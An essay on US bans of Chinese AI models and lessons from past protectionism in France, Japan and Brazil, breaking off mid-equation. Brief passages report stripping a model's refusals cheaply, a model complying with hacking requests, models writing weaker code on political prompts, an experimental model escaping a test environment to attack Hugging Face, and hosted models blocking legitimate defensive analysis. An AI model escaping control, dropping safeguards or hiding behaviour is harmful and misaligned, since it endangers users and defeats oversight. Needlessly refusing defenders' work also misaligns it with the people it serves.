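# Lessons from past technology protectionism for bans on foreign AI models

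## Bans on foreign AI models: what exists, what is proposed and the economics of the dispute

A foreign-model ban is any rule that stops people or agencies in one country from using AI models developed in another. These rules range from keeping a single chatbot off civil servants' phones to a proposal, so far only a bill in the US Senate, that would make it a crime to download any Chinese model. Most of the present dispute concerns Chinese models in the United States. It began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheaply trained model. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that R1 beat models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic on several complex tests. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3.

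Rules on AI models are so recent that researchers have measured few of their effects. But economists have closely studied several earlier restrictions on foreign technology, from cotton yarn in Napoleonic France to Huawei's telephone equipment. Those cases are the best available evidence on what a wider ban on AI models would do.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and people can use the model only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough computing power can download it, run it and adapt it by further training. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also runs an app on servers in China.

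A government can ban a hosted AI service much as it would ban any foreign supplier, by blocking the company's app or forbidding payments to it. Because users' questions and documents go to the company's servers, cutting off access also stops the flow of data.

Downloaded model weights run without a connection to the developer that a government could cut. The American rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none, so this use does not appear in customs data or spending figures. A model's origin is also easily obscured. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool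 Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the base model.

Lawmakers who ban model weights therefore have to decide which later uses and versions the ban covers. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines, a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Lawmakers could answer each question, but every answer either leaves a gap or covers products that are mostly American work.

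### The measures, from weakest to strongest

The mildest measure is a public warning, which leaves the choice to the user. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed that Commerce publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release (CNAS, 2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

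Most of the rules now in force are purchasing bans, in which a government decides what its own staff, and sometimes its contractors, may buy or run. Texas, New York and Virginia acted against DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One of the state orders also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network. The US Commerce Department and the Navy told their personnel not to use the model. Abroad, Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government barred it from the state administration that July.

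The widest of these rules is the US Department of Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek, dated 24 July 2026 but published only on 20 October. It is based on a 2018 law under which a council of agencies reviews risky suppliers and recommends exclusions. Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

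*DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), an article by the small news site Bot Mutiny based on the published notice, describes the order's terms. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and within 60 days must remove the products they already have or ask for an exception. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which includes American software that contains a DeepSeek model. It excludes national security systems, for which Congress had passed a separate law on DeepSeek in December 2025.

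The department's stated reasons apply more to the hosted service than to the weights. It cited servers in China, Chinese laws that give the state access to private companies' systems, the personal data the app collects and flaws in the iPhone version. Only one reason, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", applies to a copy running on an American server.

Several proposals would widen the purchasing bans. In May 2025 Senator Bill Cassidy's office announced a bill to stop federal contractors from using DeepSeek in their government work (*Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek*, 2025). A month later members of both parties introduced a bill requiring the government to keep a public list of models from adversary countries and bar them from federal agencies (The Star, *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal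 ban over ‘threat’*, 2025). In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Commerce Secretary for broader limits on contractors (IANS, *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*).

The most likely vehicle for a ban is the defence bill. Congress passes one every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. AI was among the main China items in both chambers' versions for fiscal 2027, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two texts in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own, but the chambers still had to agree on a common version.

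A harsher measure is to put the developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms in 2025. The Trump administration then held the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing makes it harder for the developer to get chips and software, but it does not in itself forbid Americans to use a model that the firm gives away. The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its open weights.

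Making hosts liable would affect private users indirectly. Few companies own machines that can run the largest models, so most rent capacity from a cloud provider or use a provider that already runs the model. If the law held these providers liable for harm done with the Chinese models they host, many would drop the models, and customers would lose access without a ban. CNAS has proposed a milder measure, in which Commerce would set out good practice for cloud providers that test and monitor models from untrusted developers.

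The most restrictive option is a general prohibition. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the best-known example on 29 January 2025, days after R1's release. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* describes a bill that would ban AI trade with China in either direction, joint AI research with China, and American investment in Chinese AI. Individuals who downloaded a model such as R1 would have faced up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and companies a fine of $100 million, TechInformed (2025) reported. The bill had no cosponsors when it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025).

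The Chinese model Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. By late July 2026 the White House and Congress were weighing several proposals to ban or severely limit Chinese open-weight models, according to an opinion article, *China blows past America on AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). None had become policy by mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no blanket ban and no new Entity List action over the copying of American models. It found only purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. In early December 2026 a private American company could still download a Chinese model and build a product on it.

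### The security case

The fullest case for restriction came on 20 November 2026 from the House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Andrew Garbarino, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by John Moolenaar. Both chairmen are Republicans. Over seven months, the committees collected documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, and heard classified briefings. They did not accuse the three companies of breaking any law. They make four arguments, some better supported by evidence than others.

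Access to data is the oldest worry and the one the Homeland Security order relies on. It is a serious worry for hosted services, because the Chinese state can reach the servers that hold the prompts. It is much weaker for downloaded weights, since the committees themselves accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

Hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because a flaw in a model's weights is present whoever runs the model. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, and the chairmen argue that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Their evidence includes independent research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request touched on politically sensitive subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House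 Says* (2026).

The committees place weak safeguards under the same heading, although that danger comes from other users of the models. According to a US government assessment and an American developer, Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that in CAISI's tests one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The chairmen also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are strong reasons to worry about the models but weaker reasons to stop Airbnb from using one, since the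 attacker can download the same file from anywhere in the world.

The chairmen stress dependence most and cite Huawei's network equipment as a warning. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. In the latest ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen add that Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

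The companies' own answers suggest a weaker dependence on Chinese models. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it whatever the developer later decides, so a cut-off would deny it only newer versions. That could still hurt over several years if Chinese models kept improving and no American open-weight model replaced them.

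The last strand is the copying of capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA stated that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The chairmen describe the companies using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do this. The House committees had opened their inquiry with this complaint. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) described Chinese firms repackaging American capabilities in cheaper models without the original safeguards. The committees also found that American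 firms were helping, and they cite a press report that American data-labelling companies sold about $500 million of training data a year to Chinese laboratories.

Given all this, the 12 recommendations are moderate. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones: an American open-weight initiative, a standard for identifying where a model comes from, an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product, regular evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen would allow narrow waivers for federal use. Airbnb could keep its assistant as it is under such a ban.

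### Conduct or origin

Critics of a ban reply that the law should regulate what people do with models, whatever country the models come from. Schnapper-Casteras, a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council whose firm invests in AI companies, makes this argument in the most detail. He accepts that covert distillation on an industrial scale is wrong and that the government may choose what it buys. Beyond that, he would use existing law to prosecute account fraud and trade-secret theft, and to restrict offenders' access to advanced chips. Developers can also defend themselves, as Anthropic did in October 2026 when it changed its service to make its models' reasoning harder to extract.

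His best example is an accident from the summer of 2026. By preliminary accounts, an experimental closed model from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but these blocked the work, so they finished it with a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines, which helped to contain the danger. One incident cannot establish whether American closed models or Chinese open ones are riskier on average, but this one is evidence against using a model's origin as a simple test for danger.

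Rules on conduct take effect only after the harm, and they bind only people whom a court can reach, which mostly excludes the staff of a laboratory in Hangzhou. Whether such rules are enough depends largely on how good testing is. If evaluators can find a bad behaviour in a model, a rule can forbid that behaviour whatever the model's origin. If a developer can hide something that no test finds, the developer's identity is one of the few signals left, and restricting models by origin starts to make sense for power grids and defence contractors, even if not for low-risk uses such as restaurant deliveries. CNAS takes a similar middle position, rejecting both a ban and indifference and asking for more testing and direct pressure on the Chinese developers.

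Beijing sees the whole effort as commercial. After the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and undermining fair competition, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Motives in Washington are mixed. In a news report reposted by Slashdot, a House committee aide said the inquiry was also examining whether the US open-weight strategy gave American companies any option besides costly or restricted domestic models and "cheap, capable" Chinese ones.

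### The economics

Protection is any measure that shields domestic producers from foreign competition, whatever its stated purpose. Most of its cost usually falls on downstream users, the firms and individuals who use the restricted product to make or do something else. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, are downstream users of AI models.

An invented example with four such firms shows how the costs and gains arise. Each firm wants a model to answer its customers' messages for a year. The service is worth at most $100,000 to the first, $90,000 to the second, $80,000 to the third and $50,000 to the fourth. A foreign model does the job for $30,000 per firm, computing included, and all four buy it. Buyer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, is $70,000 + $60,000 + $50,000 + $20,000 = $200,000. One domestic developer offers an equally good model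 but sells nothing, because each customer costs it $40,000 to serve.

Now the government bans the foreign model, which leaves the domestic developer with the market to itself. The developer earns most by charging $80,000. Three firms pay, the fourth does not buy, and buyer surplus falls to $30,000. The developer makes $40,000 on each of three customers, or $120,000. All of this is rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow, because rivals with the same costs would have driven the price down to $40,000. Buyers have lost $170,000, of which the developer has gained $120,000. The other $50,000 is a net loss, made up of $30,000 in higher costs to serve three customers domestically and the $20,000 benefit that the fourth firm no longer gets.

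If several domestic developers compete, the price settles at $40,000, all four firms keep buying, and the ban costs them $40,000 in total instead of $170,000. Alternatively, a taxpayer subsidy of $10,000 per customer would let the domestic developer match the foreign price. No firm would lose access, and taxpayers would pay at most $40,000 a year. The House committees' proposal for an American open-weight initiative is closer to a subsidy than to a ban.

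The main economic defence of protection is the infant-industry argument, which holds that temporary protection lets a new industry learn enough to compete without it. The argument can start from CNAS's claim that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. Suppose that the ban in the example lasts three years, costs buyers $120,000 in total, and leaves several domestic developers competing with each other. Practice then brings the domestic cost down to $20,000, and the ban ends. Buyers are now $40,000 a year better off than they were with the foreign model, and after three more years they have recovered the $120,000, ignoring interest.

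The calculation holds only if the foreign price has stayed at $30,000. If it had also fallen to $20,000, buyers would have gained nothing from the ban, and if it had fallen to $10,000, they would still be worse off. The argument also requires a reason why private investors would not cover the early losses themselves. The usual reason is that know-how leaks to rivals who paid nothing for it.

The fourth firm stops buying and the rent is the same size whether legislators feared espionage or wanted to help a domestic developer. If the motive was security, though, the $170,000 is the price of whatever safety the ban provides, and that may be worth paying. The price depends heavily on the ban's scope. A purchasing ban for civilian agencies affects a small share of buyers, while a general prohibition affects all of them, including startups whose foreign competitors could still use the cheaper model.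 In July 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called this "a tax on intelligence".

The same questions about capability, prices, safety, foreign rivals and duration apply to each earlier restriction. The first is whether domestic producers caught up, which historians can often measure as a technology lag, the number of years by which a protected industry trails the best price and performance available abroad. The second is how much downstream users paid and who collected the rent. The third is whether the restriction removed the danger cited to justify it, moved it elsewhere or created a new one, and whether protected producers spent their extra profit on making safer products. The fourth is whether foreign rivals shrank, found other customers or built substitutes for what they could no longer buy. The last is how long the restriction stayed in place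 and what ended it.

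## French cotton spinning and Japanese computers: two industries that grew under protection

The infant-industry argument depends on whether a sheltered industry learns enough to compete, which economists find hard to test. Governments usually protect an industry across a whole country, and often choose one they already expect to do well, so if it later thrives, nobody can tell whether it would have done so without protection. French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars comes closest to a clean test, because the protection was a side effect of war and reached some regions much more than others. Japan's computer industry, which grew up behind deliberate protection from about 1960, allows no such comparison, but historians know in detail how the protection worked.

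### An accidental experiment

In the mid-eighteenth century Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. British inventors then built machines, such as the spinning jenny, on which one worker could spin many threads at once. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 jennies and France had about 900. Britain banned the export of the machines and the emigration of workers who understood them. The French government sent industrial spies, subsidised machine builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers, while mill owners recruited British engineers. These efforts had put hundreds of machines to work by 1789, but machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London when the blockade began.

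Napoleon declared his blockade in late 1806 to hurt Britain by closing Europe's ports to British goods, not to help French mills. The war had already disrupted trade for three years. His troops sealed the coast of the French Empire fairly well, but smugglers went round it. In the north they had to work from the North Sea island of Helgoland and from Gothenburg in Sweden, and bring goods in through German territory. In the south they could use Gibraltar, Malta and, after Spain rose against French rule in 1808, the passes of the Pyrenees. Northern France, which had been nearest to British suppliers, became hard to reach, while much less changed for the south.

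Réka Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to measure the effects of protection. A longer trade route raises the price of imported yarn, much as a tariff would. Economists normally cannot separate the effect of distance from a region's other characteristics because distance stays fixed, but the blockade changed the routes. Juhász used Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, to find which ports handled British trade before and during the war. She calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district), counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land. The average route grew from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055.

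To measure the industry she used mechanised spindles, each of which holds one thread, and found their numbers in officials' reports from 1803 and 1812. In the 2015 working version of the paper, she estimated this equation for 88 of the empire's 109 departments:

S = α + δ + γ ln D + error

S is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants in a department in a given year, and D is the length of its route to London. The term α accounts for fixed differences between departments, and δ for changes that affected all departments in a given year, so γ measures how much more spinning grew where the route lengthened more. Juhász estimated γ at 33.11, so doubling the length of a department's route added about 33.11 × ln 2, or 23, spindles per thousand inhabitants. The predicted gain for a department at the 75th percentile of increase in distance exceeded the gain for one at the 25th percentile by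 about as many spindles as the average department had in 1812.

The industry's geography changed accordingly. In 1803 the two departments with the most spindles were around Lyon, in the south. By 1812 the leaders were Seine-Maritime and Nord, near the English Channel. Over the same period, the empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Mills went bankrupt near the Spanish border, where smuggled goods came in most easily.

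Because the war changed many things at once, Juhász tested other explanations. Coal deposits and fast-flowing streams did not account for the pattern. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British trade and had no new machinery to adopt, did not shift towards the regions with the longest routes. If army recruitment had made labour scarce in those regions, their mills would have used more machinery per worker, but they did not. Raw cotton became much more expensive, but about equally in the north and south.

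### How long the advantage lasted

The northern lead lasted for generations after the blockade. For each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection, it had two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Spinning jennies wore out in about ten years, so these were not the original machines. Southern departments meanwhile lost spindles, which is evidence against the idea that British technology was slowly spreading across France and would have reached them eventually.

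Juhász also found signs that know-how spread between firms, which the infant-industry argument relies on. Mills in departments with more spindles in 1812 produced more per worker in 1840. Between 1803 and 1806, when she could follow individual firms, nearly all the growth came from new firms rather than from old ones expanding.

The wider benefit did not last as long. Industrial output per head was higher in the better-protected departments in 1860, but by 1896 Juhász could no longer detect a difference. These long-run estimates are also less reliable than the wartime ones. They use only the part of each department's 1812 capacity that the change in routes predicts, and that prediction is generally weaker than statisticians like, which can bias the results. Juhász replies that a serious problem of this kind would have made her estimates much less precise than they are.

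### What France as a whole gained

Juhász compared French regions with each other, so her method cannot show whether France as a whole benefited. Her estimate leaves out effects on the whole country, such as a general rise in the price of yarn. Some of the growth in the north may also have replaced mills that failed in the south.

Weavers and their customers paid for the protection. In Eure, a northern department, common yarn sold during the blockade for two to three times its earlier London price, partly because raw cotton also became more expensive. Juhász did not weigh this cost against the mills' gains. She points out that a subsidy to producers generally does less harm than a tariff, and she does not present her findings as an argument for protecting similar industries.

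The protection also lasted longer than the study's title suggests. After 1815 the trade route from Britain to northern France was short again, but France banned British textiles until a trade treaty in 1860, and then charged tariffs of 20 to 30 percent. Juhász therefore looked at exports, since French trade barriers did not protect the mills in foreign markets. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade. By 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5 percent of its exports.

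French mills still lagged behind British ones after half a century of protection. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a critique by a pseudonymous economic-history blogger, quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts on the industry in the late 1850s. Output per worker in French cotton spinning was about 40 percent of the British figure, roughly Britain's level in 1830, which is a technology lag of nearly 30 years. French wages were more than a third lower, yet French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more.

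In eastern France, the share of spinning machines that were automatic rose from 9 percent in 1856 to 80 percent in 1868, around the time the market opened. Steam power was also spreading in those years, so the treaty may not explain the whole increase, but the timing suggests that competition made owners replace old equipment that protection had let them keep.

In a reply that Pseudoerasmus reproduces, Juhász accepted that French cloth could not compete with British cloth, but added that it is hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early without protection. Evidence from the rest of the Continent supports her, since in 1850 only Belgium, which had also belonged to the French Empire, came close to French levels of cotton spinning. Most likely, protection got the factories built, and decades more of it then held them back.

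### How Japan built a computer industry

Japan started making computers in the late 1950s, about ten years after the United States. In 1961 foreign machines still made up 79 percent of the value of computers delivered in Japan. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a domestic industry, and *Computers, Inc*, Marie Anchordoguy's history of the effort, describes MITI's mixture of protection, public finance and joint research. Her article *Mastering the market* (1988) asks how a government can draw firms into a new industry and get them to invest "without sapping their initiative".

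Japan first protected its computer makers at the border. A buyer needed official approval to import a computer, and until 1972 the tariff was 15 percent on main units and 25 percent on peripheral equipment such as printers and disk drives. The government also favoured Japanese machines for its own offices. By August 1963 the national universities had 20 domestic computers and one foreign one.

MITI wanted IBM's technology as well as relief from its competition. IBM, the American company that dominated the world market, needed the Japanese government's permission for its wholly owned subsidiary to build computers in Japan and send the profits home. MITI gave permission in 1960 in exchange for licences to IBM's basic patents, which 13 Japanese companies obtained. According to Shimamoto's *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (2021), IBM also agreed to delay local production for two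 years, so its popular 1401 model was not built in Japan until 1963. Within three years every major Japanese maker except Fujitsu had also licensed designs from one of IBM's American competitors. Fujitsu still became the largest of them, so a foreign partner was not essential, although Fujitsu did have the IBM patents.

The most unusual part of the policy was a leasing company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), which MITI and seven manufacturers set up in 1961. IBM rented out its machines instead of selling them. Customers liked this, but a maker that rented out computers had to pay to build them up front and wait years to earn the money back. JECC bought machines from the makers and rented them out for 1/44 of the price per month, so the makers were paid immediately and JECC took nearly four years to recover its outlay. It borrowed about half its money from a state bank at below-market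 rates.

Manufacturers still had good reason to improve their computers under JECC. When a customer returned a machine, the manufacturer had to buy it back at its remaining value on JECC's books, so a maker whose products quickly became obsolete could face many expensive returns.

MITI's joint research had mixed results. In the first project, FONTAC, Fujitsu, Oki and NEC worked together from 1962 to build a rival to a large IBM model. They finished it in 1964 and never sold it, though they used parts of the technology in later products. In the early 1970s MITI sorted the six main computer makers into three pairs and paid half the cost of developing machines to match IBM's System 370. The grants totaled $195.9 million between April 1972 and March 1977, and all three pairs released new lines of computers.

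Scott Callon, who studied MITI's later research consortia, concluded that nobody can force competing companies to cooperate. He told of NEC and Hitachi engineers who came to a Fujitsu site to work on a joint supercomputer and could not use the bus that served the site, according to MIT Technology Review.

### The opening of the market

MITI announced the end of import quotas on computer main units in December 1975, and on 1 April 1976 the government fully opened the industry to foreign trade and investment. There was no surge of foreign computers. The US General Accounting Office's *United States-Japan Trade* (1979) described Japanese hardware as comparable to American hardware and Japanese software as still behind. Japanese firms held 56.5 percent of the home market in 1976, compared with about 21 percent of deliveries by value 15 years earlier. Exports of complete machines and equipment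 quadrupled from $83 million in 1974 to $331 million in 1978, although a large share came from IBM's Japanese factories.

The opening was also less complete than it appears from the date. When the quotas ended, MITI wrote to public bodies, utilities and banks urging them to buy Japanese machines. The tariff on main units stayed at 13.5 percent until 1978. The government kept funding research, including a programme in advanced chips, and Japan's chip exports later caused a dispute with Washington. But the announced opening had given the firms a deadline to produce machines that customers would choose, and by 1976 they had done so.

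It is harder to say how much of this the policy caused. There is no unprotected Japan to compare against, and the computer makers had other strengths. Toshiba and Mitsubishi, for example, were large electrical companies that could draw on other income in poor years, since computers made up only 5 or 6 percent of their production. The Japanese evidence is much weaker than the French evidence on cause and effect, but it shows more clearly that an industry could catch up with the best foreign hardware.

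### Conditions that helped

Both governments kept out foreign products while domestic producers continued to learn from abroad. French mills had British engineers and copied British machines before the blockade began, and Japanese computer makers had American patents and designs. This is harder to do with AI models because a downloadable model is both a product and a source of technical knowledge that other developers can study and adapt. A purchasing ban for civilian agencies leaves private laboratories free to study Chinese models, but a general ban on downloads would cut off both the product and the knowledge.

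Protected firms in both countries still faced domestic competition. France had many small mills, and new ones kept entering. Japan had six main producers as well as IBM, which built its machines locally and held 32 percent of the installed base by value in 1970. Japanese makers had to compete at home with the world's leading computer company, though on terms that favoured them. A ban that removed Chinese models entirely would leave American developers of open-weight models with competition only from each other and whatever pressure closed models put on them.

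The two cases differ in how protection ended. Northern France lost its special advantage when peace came in 1815, but national protection continued for another 45 years, and the industry was still far behind Britain's when it ended. Japan opened its market on a known date after roughly 15 years. Two industries cannot prove that the date made the difference, especially as French industry faced a much older and larger competitor in Lancashire. But the comparison fits the theory, which justifies protection only while an industry is still learning.

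The two cases also differ in what protection cost other industries. French weavers paid heavily for yarn during the blockade. Japanese computer users seem to have fared better, since they could still get IBM's locally made machines and the government allowed extra depreciation on any advanced computer, Japanese or foreign. GAO reported that in 1976 Japan had almost half as many computer installations as the United States and about a third of its economic output. This suggests that there was no severe shortage, but the cost to users may still have been substantial, because the count doesn't reflect the size of the installations or what users paid for them.

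Both industries also started well behind a foreign leader. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), an article on the French study, Juhász said that infant-industry arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". She was thinking of American steel, but the remark applies to AI too. The United States leads in closed models, so its case for infant-industry protection has to rest on open-weight models, where Chinese developers are ahead. But American companies already have the know-how to build those too. If they publish few strong ones because giving them away earns too little, practice behind a trade barrier will not solve the problem.

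### Were these successes picked afterwards?

Any country that protects enough industries will have a few successes, and historians tend to study those. The French case partly avoids this selection problem because no official chose to promote cotton. Napoleon disliked the industry's dependence on imported fibre, put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. But Juhász chose to study cotton knowing how the industry had turned out, and the blockade sheltered every French industry that competed with Britain. Her comparisons with wool and leather test whether something other than protection caused the shift in cotton spinning, but they don't show how often protection produced a new industry.

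Shimamoto offers a better test for Japan by comparing three industries that were not yet established there before the 1950s and that MITI promoted for similar reasons. For aircraft, MITI set up a single, partly state-owned company to design and sell a passenger plane, the YS-11. Manufacturers built the parts as subcontractors and received their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. By 1970 the company had lost far more than its capital, and Japan has not put a wholly domestic airliner into production since.

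In petrochemicals, MITI tried to keep newcomers out by raising the minimum plant size, which reached 300,000 tons of ethylene a year in 1967. Firms that wanted to enter built plants of the required size, encouraged by official demand forecasts that proved far too high, and the industry had much more capacity than it could use throughout the 1970s.

Only computers turned out roughly as MITI had hoped, and only after manufacturers rejected its original plan. In 1960 MITI proposed merging computer production into one state-backed company, much as it had done with aircraft. The manufacturers refused, so MITI instead helped with sales and research while they competed in production. Shimamoto concludes that public support worked where it did not interfere with competition. The comparison offers some support for this conclusion, but the industries also differed in other ways. Military customers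 bought almost 90 percent of the aircraft industry's output in 1959, and aircraft makers treated civilian planes as a sideline.

Protection had mixed results in other industries and countries. Japan's car industry, which the government effectively closed to outsiders until 1971, was the country's largest exporter by 1978. New England's textile mills had enormous protection, but in 1904 it still cost more to make cloth there than in Lancashire. Similar policies accompanied rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but stagnation in much of Latin America, and Brazil's ban on foreign computers went much worse than Japan's restrictions. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, a survey of nineteenth-century policies, call the research that evaluates them "thin, but growing". Until that research covers more of the failures, nobody can say how often protection builds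 an industry that lasts.

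## Brazil's ban on foreign computers, 1977 to 1992

Brazil began protecting its computer makers in 1977, a year after Japan opened its market. Like Japan, it protected them for about 15 years, but it kept foreign companies out of the small-computer market entirely, and its industry never caught up as Japan's did. Economists have directly estimated what the policy cost buyers.

### How the market reserve worked

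Brazil was under military rule until 1985. *Computer Bargaining in México and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck, 2012), which draws on interviews with officials and company executives in 1987, gives several reasons the government wanted a computer industry. The state was buying more and more computers, and after oil prices jumped in 1973 and 1974 it needed to cut imports. The navy had realised how much it depended on foreign technology when it bought advanced British frigates. Brazilian universities were training many more computer engineers, but foreign companies did their research at home and had little use for these engineers. Some of them went to work for the agencies that regulated the industry.

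The first import control, in 1973, applied only to public-sector purchases, according to the news bulletin SUNS (1986). In 1977 the government went much further with the market reserve, a policy that allowed only Brazilian-owned companies to supply small computers. IBM and its American competitor Burroughs could keep building mainframes, the largest machines, at their plants in Brazil, but they could not supply microcomputers, even ones built there.

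The Special Secretariat for Informatics (SEI) enforced the reserve, mainly through import licences. A company that wanted a foreign computer, or foreign parts for a Brazilian one, had to apply to SEI first. SEI could refuse if a Brazilian firm made something similar, and it restricted licences for foreign technology on the same grounds. Other rules required computer makers to buy many of their parts from Brazilian suppliers.

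In 1984 Congress passed the Informatics Law, which gave the reserve a legal basis for eight years. According to Seward's history of the policy, the main civilian parties that had backed the law also controlled the elected government that took over in 1985. The policy kept expanding, from minicomputers and microcomputers to many other kinds of electronic equipment.

Brazil's computer industry grew quickly at first, from 614 microcomputers made in 1980 to about 183,000 in 1986. Nearly all were copies of American designs, such as the Apple and later the IBM PC. Hundreds of firms could enter the business because they only had to assemble computers from chips sold worldwide.

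### Raids and smugglers

Large companies and public bodies could not evade the reserve because inspectors could easily raid them, as Luzio and Greenstein (1993) explained in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*. Individuals and small firms bought from smugglers instead. If a smuggled machine broke down, its owner had to find a repairer who also worked illegally, but most individual buyers seem to have thought the risk worth taking. Brazilian makers therefore sold almost entirely to big domestic firms and the public sector.

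In 1987, a standard IBM-compatible PC with a printer cost an average of $5,850 from a Brazilian maker and $1,850 in the United States, according to figures Beck took from a São Paulo consultancy. A smuggler charged $2,460, a third more than the American price but less than half the legal Brazilian price.

Smuggled machines made up about a quarter of the microcomputers in use in 1987. By 1991, according to one estimate, smugglers had 65 percent of the PC market. Both figures are rough because smuggled goods usually go unrecorded, but the trade was evidently large.

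According to Seward, protected firms that did serious research often lost business to rivals that smuggled in components or copied foreign technology. The firms that spent least on learning therefore often had the lowest costs, the reverse of what the infant-industry argument requires.

### Comparing unlike machines

To measure how far Brazil lagged, Luzio and Greenstein compared Brazilian and American computers that differed in memory, disks and processors. They used hedonic pricing, a statistical method that estimates how much buyers pay for each feature of a product. Economists can use those estimates to calculate what the same set of features would have cost in another year or country.

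Their data came from price lists in the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* between October 1984 and July 1992, with 2,461 prices for 513 Brazilian models. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

ln P = α + T + A + β₁ ln X₁ + β₂ ln X₂ + … + error

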